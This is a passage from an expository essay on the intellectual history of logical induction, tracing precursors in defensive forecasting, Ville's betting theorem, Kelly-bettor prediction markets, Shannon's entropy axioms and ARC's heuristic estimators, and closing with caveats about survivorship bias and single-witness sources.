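approach 0 for every sufficiently smooth weighting w, whatever the weather does. A weighting might count forecasts near 30% fully and gradually ignore those further away.

Rounding the forecasts at random then gives calibration in the ordinary sense. In Kakade and Foster's example, a listener who hears 0.8606 rounds it to 0.87 with probability 6% and to 0.86 otherwise. They wanted to show how players who all respond to one public forecast can learn to play a game, and had no interest in unproved theorems.

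Vovk and colleagues came closer in 2005, because they had the general idea of turning requirements into opponents. Their theorem converts any law of probability expressed as a continuous betting strategy into a forecasting algorithm that obeys the law. They also had reason to expect that betting strategies could express many such laws, because the French mathematician Jean Ville had shown that every test of a probability forecast can be expressed as a betting strategy. If an event has a probability below ε, some strategy starts with $1, never goes into debt, and ends up with more than 1/ε dollars whenever the event happens. For example, a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, and a gambler who stakes everything on heads each time turns $1 into $1,024 if that happens and loses the dollar otherwise.

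Ville's theorem makes the insight on the walk less surprising. Garrabrant saw that a method that fails either of his two tests loses money to some gambler. Someone trained in this tradition would have expected that of almost any reasonable test. They would also have known to check for trivial solutions. Vovk and colleagues point out that a forecaster who only has to make the errors cancel out overall can do so by announcing only 0% and 100%. Such forecasts are useless, even though they keep the running total of the errors between −1 and 1.

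In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, Vovk (2007) allowed experts to base their advice on the forecaster's own prediction, provided that the dependence is continuous. The forecaster still does as well as the best expert, up to a constant. These "second-guessing" experts closely resemble traders who can see today's prices.

The idea of reading a market's prices as the beliefs of a learner also had a recent precedent, and this is the one that the 2016 paper cites. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who follow the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to bet. A trader who believes that an event has probability p, when the price is m and lower than p, stakes the fraction

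(p − m) / (1 − m)

of its wealth, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. When every trader does this, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose two traders start with half the money each. One always gives such events a probability of 90%, and the other 30%.

| | First trader's share of the money | Second trader's share | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
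| At the start | 50% | 50% | 60¢ |
| If the first event happens | 75% | 25% | 75¢ |
| If it doesn't | 12.5% | 87.5% | 37.5¢ |

The market has learned even though neither trader's beliefs have changed. The new shares are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives to "the first trader is right" and "the second trader is right", starting from even odds. In a simulation of 150 events with 100 traders whose beliefs were fixed, the price followed the observed frequency very closely.

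Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds after any number of events, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. If accuracy is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/s), where s is that trader's initial share of the money. With 100 equally rich traders, this bound is about 4.6, less than a forecaster loses by answering 50% to seven questions. No theorem about logical inductors gives nearly as strong a guarantee at a finite time.

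Their traders can also bet only part of what the Kelly rule recommends. A trader that does this acts as if its belief lay between its actual belief and the market price. If it bets nothing, it accepts the market price, much as Garrabrant's sleeping experts could stay out of a question.

None of these results covers unproved statements, because they all assume that every outcome arrives before the next forecast. They also treat each question separately. A Kelly bettor needs a belief about the event itself, so it can't profit just from noticing that two prices conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as extending the market idea to every sentence of a formal language.

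Still, Gaifman had defined coherence for logical statements in 1964, and Levin had the continuity argument in 1976. Nobody combined them for forty years. Hardly anybody was working on the question, and those who were had little contact with the people who had the tools. The mathematics doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since Garrabrant and Taylor needed only a day for the central proof once they had the question. Even in 2025, the tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* described its techniques as "powerful and underappreciated". A search of the literature on betting and forecasting might have led the Los Angeles group to gamblers well before 2016, but they would have had to know to look there.

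### Two other searches that began with requirements

The best-known success of this kind is Claude Shannon's. In 1948 Shannon wanted a measure H of how uncertain someone is about which of several outcomes will occur, given their probabilities, and asked it to meet three conditions:

- H changes continuously with the probabilities.
- If all outcomes are equally likely, H increases with their number.
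- If someone makes a choice in two stages, H is the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of the second.

Shannon's example of the last condition has outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can also reach them by tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, choosing between two options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. So

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ · H(2/3, 1/3).

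Shannon proved that the entropy, −Σ p log p, is the only formula that meets all three conditions, apart from a constant that sets the unit. In bits, the left side is 1.459, and the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.918, which is also 1.459.

Anyone who accepts Shannon's three conditions has to accept entropy, but the logical induction criterion leaves far more open. It fixes some long-run prices, such as 10 cents for claims about digits of π that no fast program can predict. But listing the traders in a different order can produce another logical inductor, and two inductors may forever give different probabilities to a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The criterion also doesn't determine what probability to give the twin prime conjecture today.

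Yet the list at the front of Shannon's paper, like the seventeen requirements, helps persuade the reader but is a poor guide to how the work was done. He wrote that the theory didn't need the theorem, which was there mainly to make the definition plausible, and that the definition's real justification lay in its implications.

Another search hasn't ended so neatly. In 2022 Paul Christiano and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, asked for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it, and returns a best guess that further arguments can change. It would treat two things as independent until an argument shows otherwise.

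A number near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, so a first guess at the chance that two such numbers, n and n + 2, are both prime is 1 in 52,900. Noticing that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate to 1 in 26,450. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 35,000.

Christiano and colleagues listed properties that such an estimator should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. No candidate they knew of had all these properties. In 2024 the Center's researchers explored a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and ran into obstacles too.

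In 2025 the Center took up a narrower goal, estimating a neural network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs does with the same amount of computing. That November, its researchers reported faster progress since the change. The new goal resembles the Benford test because a proposed method either does at least as well as random sampling or doesn't. The faster progress fits the view that the concrete test did more for logical induction than the long list of requirements. But this is only one more case, and the estimator may be a harder problem or one without a solution.

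### Judging a method by one success

People study logical induction because it worked, so it is a biased sample. Suppose a hundred groups attack ill-defined problems by setting themselves concrete tests, and five succeed. Someone who reads only about those five will see that they all used concrete tests and may conclude that such tests lead to success, even though the other ninety-five groups used them too. To learn whether the tests help, someone would have to compare how often groups succeed with and without them, and nobody has collected those figures.

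Successes can also go unpublished. For much of the six months after the discovery, Garrabrant and colleagues weren't sure they wanted to make logical induction public, and if they had decided against it, there would be no case to study.

Garrabrant's timeline partly makes up for this by including failures. The same few people worked on the problem for 32 months before the insight, so one can compare their unproductive periods with their productive ones. The eight months without a definite test ended with an abandoned proposal, while the eighteen months that began with the Benford test produced three algorithms that passed some version of it, and then the criterion. That comparison favours concrete tests, but the researchers were also gaining experience, and Garrabrant was working on the problem full time from December 2015.

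The score of twelve requirements out of seventeen has a similar weakness. People who already know which theorems they can prove may unintentionally favor requirements that match them. The paper partly guards against this by listing five requirements that the algorithm fails or may fail. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their solution meets formal requirements that Savage stated in 1967 and others that Eells named in 1990, too early for either to have chosen them to suit the theory.

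The story of the discovery comes from only one participant, Garrabrant, who wrote it down afterwards because people kept asking. He says he isn't sure how much of the problem he had in mind when he wrote his first post in June 2013, and he can't remember which parts of the rescaling proposal he had by that December. The date of the main insight was corrected after a reader suggested that it was "probably February 2016".

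Other documents support the outline. The papers on the Benford test and on inductive coherence appeared before the criterion, and MIRI's announcement of them describes two separate problems that nobody had managed to solve together. Garrabrant's memory is the only source for the day of the discovery, including the walk, the conversation at the office and Taylor's suggestion. One reason to trust his account is that he gives much of the credit to others: continuity to Taylor, inductive coherence to Fallenstein, and the better of the two early proposals to Demski.
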